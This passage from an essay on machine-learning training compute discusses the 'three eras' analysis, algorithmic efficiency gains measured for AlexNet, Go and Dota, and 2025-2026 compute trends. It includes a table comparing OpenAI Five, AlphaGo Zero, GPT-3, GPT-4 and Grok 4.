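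"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" explains the difference by splitting the data into two groups. According to the paper, the compute used by most systems doubled steadily every 5.7 months. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began a separate series of much larger projects, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. On this account, OpenAI's line was steep because it combined the two groups, so the jump from ordinary systems to very large ones looked like growth.

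The result depends on which systems go into which group. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the very large ones by eye, then looked for a threshold that would reproduce their choice. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from about the same time, on a logarithmic scale. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 lengthens the doubling time of the large group from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact threshold matters little. They say that OpenAI Five could reasonably go in either group. They also dropped systems more than two standard deviations below the average, many of which also played games, such as poker and hide-and-seek.

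Training compute for games alone showed no consistent trend. Across 13 game-playing systems, the best estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, but the data were also compatible with no growth. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the sample may be too small, that different games may have different needs, or that nobody was systematically pushing for larger runs in games, as people were in language. This fits the history of Go, where KataGo came after AlphaGo Zero but used far less compute.

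They also separately analyzed the systems that set new records for compute. According to their text, the doubling time for these systems after 2015 is about a year with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, and much shorter without them. Their table shows a smaller difference, with a doubling time of 8.5 months with them and 7.5 months without them.

It is doubtful whether there were two separate trends. One reason Sevilla and colleagues give for separating them is that companies suddenly became willing to spend much more. Their main example is the $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is probably at least four times too high. A single trend with AlphaGo Zero as an outlier explains most of the same facts, and Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

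### Less compute for the same result

Unlike the size of the largest runs, the compute needed for a particular result falls as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy on the same photographs. By 2019 it took 44 times less than in 2012, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computing only 11 times cheaper over the same period.

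They also estimated the savings for Go and Dota. For Go, they multiplied two factors. AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero in total, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 8$$

This estimate may combine figures from AlphaZero's two Go runs. The total of about 420 petaflop/s-days fits the shorter run, but Hernandez and Brown cite the 2018 journal paper, which describes the longer run, and that one used about 4,200. If the 390,000 steps belong to the longer run, AlphaZero needed about 2,300 petaflop/s-days to match AlphaGo Zero, more than the 1,860 that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero itself. Better evidence that Go came to require less compute is that KataGo used about one-fiftieth as much as ELF OpenGo.

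Hernandez and Brown give a factor of five for Dota, from comparing Rerun with OpenAI Five, and point out that adapting to Valve's changes to the game accounts for some of it. Over the year from the start of the original run to the end of Rerun, the compute needed halved about every five months. Counting only the two months after the match against OG, when the savings came, gives a halving every 25 days, but that rate is misleading because OpenAI had been learning how to train the bot for much longer. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the Go and Dota rates with the rate for images, since the Go and Dota rates cover short periods and mostly the work of a single research group.

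They probably underestimate progress in another way, because they can only measure savings after somebody first achieves a result. Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up version of DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody would try that, so the data don't include the saving.

These savings are hard to use in planning a project like the Dota bot, because they mostly help later teams and in 2017 OpenAI was trying to be first. Laboratories also tend to use the savings to build more ambitious systems. Hernandez and Brown estimate that methods became 25 times more efficient between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiply the two to estimate that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more effective compute in 2018 than in 2012.

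### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard. For notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4 times a year in its text and 4.7 in its table. All of these rates are about half the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI reported in 2018, and fairly close to the growth in OpenAI's chart if the game-playing systems are excluded.

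Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so training compute grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found that training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months by around 2027 and sees little economic sense in longer runs. OpenAI Five's run had already passed that length by 2019, taking almost ten months including interruptions.

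Carey's question about money now applies to larger sums. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in compute is likely to slow because the next steps cost hundreds of billions of dollars and have uncertain returns, so investors will want to see how one generation of products sells before they pay for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, which slows growth further.

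The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a language model that Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in 2026. The table compares it with the earlier runs, using Epoch AI's values and, for AlphaGo Zero, also OpenAI's.

| Run | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 | 1.1 billion times as much |
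| Dota 2 1v1 bot | August 2017 | 7 | 830,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, learning only | October 2017 | 7.5 | 770,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's value | October 2017 | 1,860 | 3,100 times |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | 770 | 7,500 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,600 | 1,600 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 240,000 | 24 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.8 million | – |

When OpenAI Five beat OG, its training run was one of the largest in the world. It had used 35 times as much compute as GPT-2, the language model OpenAI had announced two months earlier, and nearly eight times as much as anything else Epoch AI lists up to that date. Little more than a year later, GPT-3 used almost five times as much as OpenAI Five.

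OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero both used more compute than the long-run trend would predict for their dates. From AlexNet to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5.1-fold a year on average. At that steady rate, the largest runs would have reached OpenAI Five's compute in January 2020, nine months after its match against OG. They would have reached OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero in the summer of 2020, almost three years after DeepMind published it.

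The hardware OpenAI wanted in 2017 is tiny by today's standards. If Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs were K80s, about 43 H100s would match their combined rated speed. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Running at a third of its rated speed, that fleet could do the arithmetic of OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days in two minutes. The training itself would take far longer, because the updates have to happen one after another.
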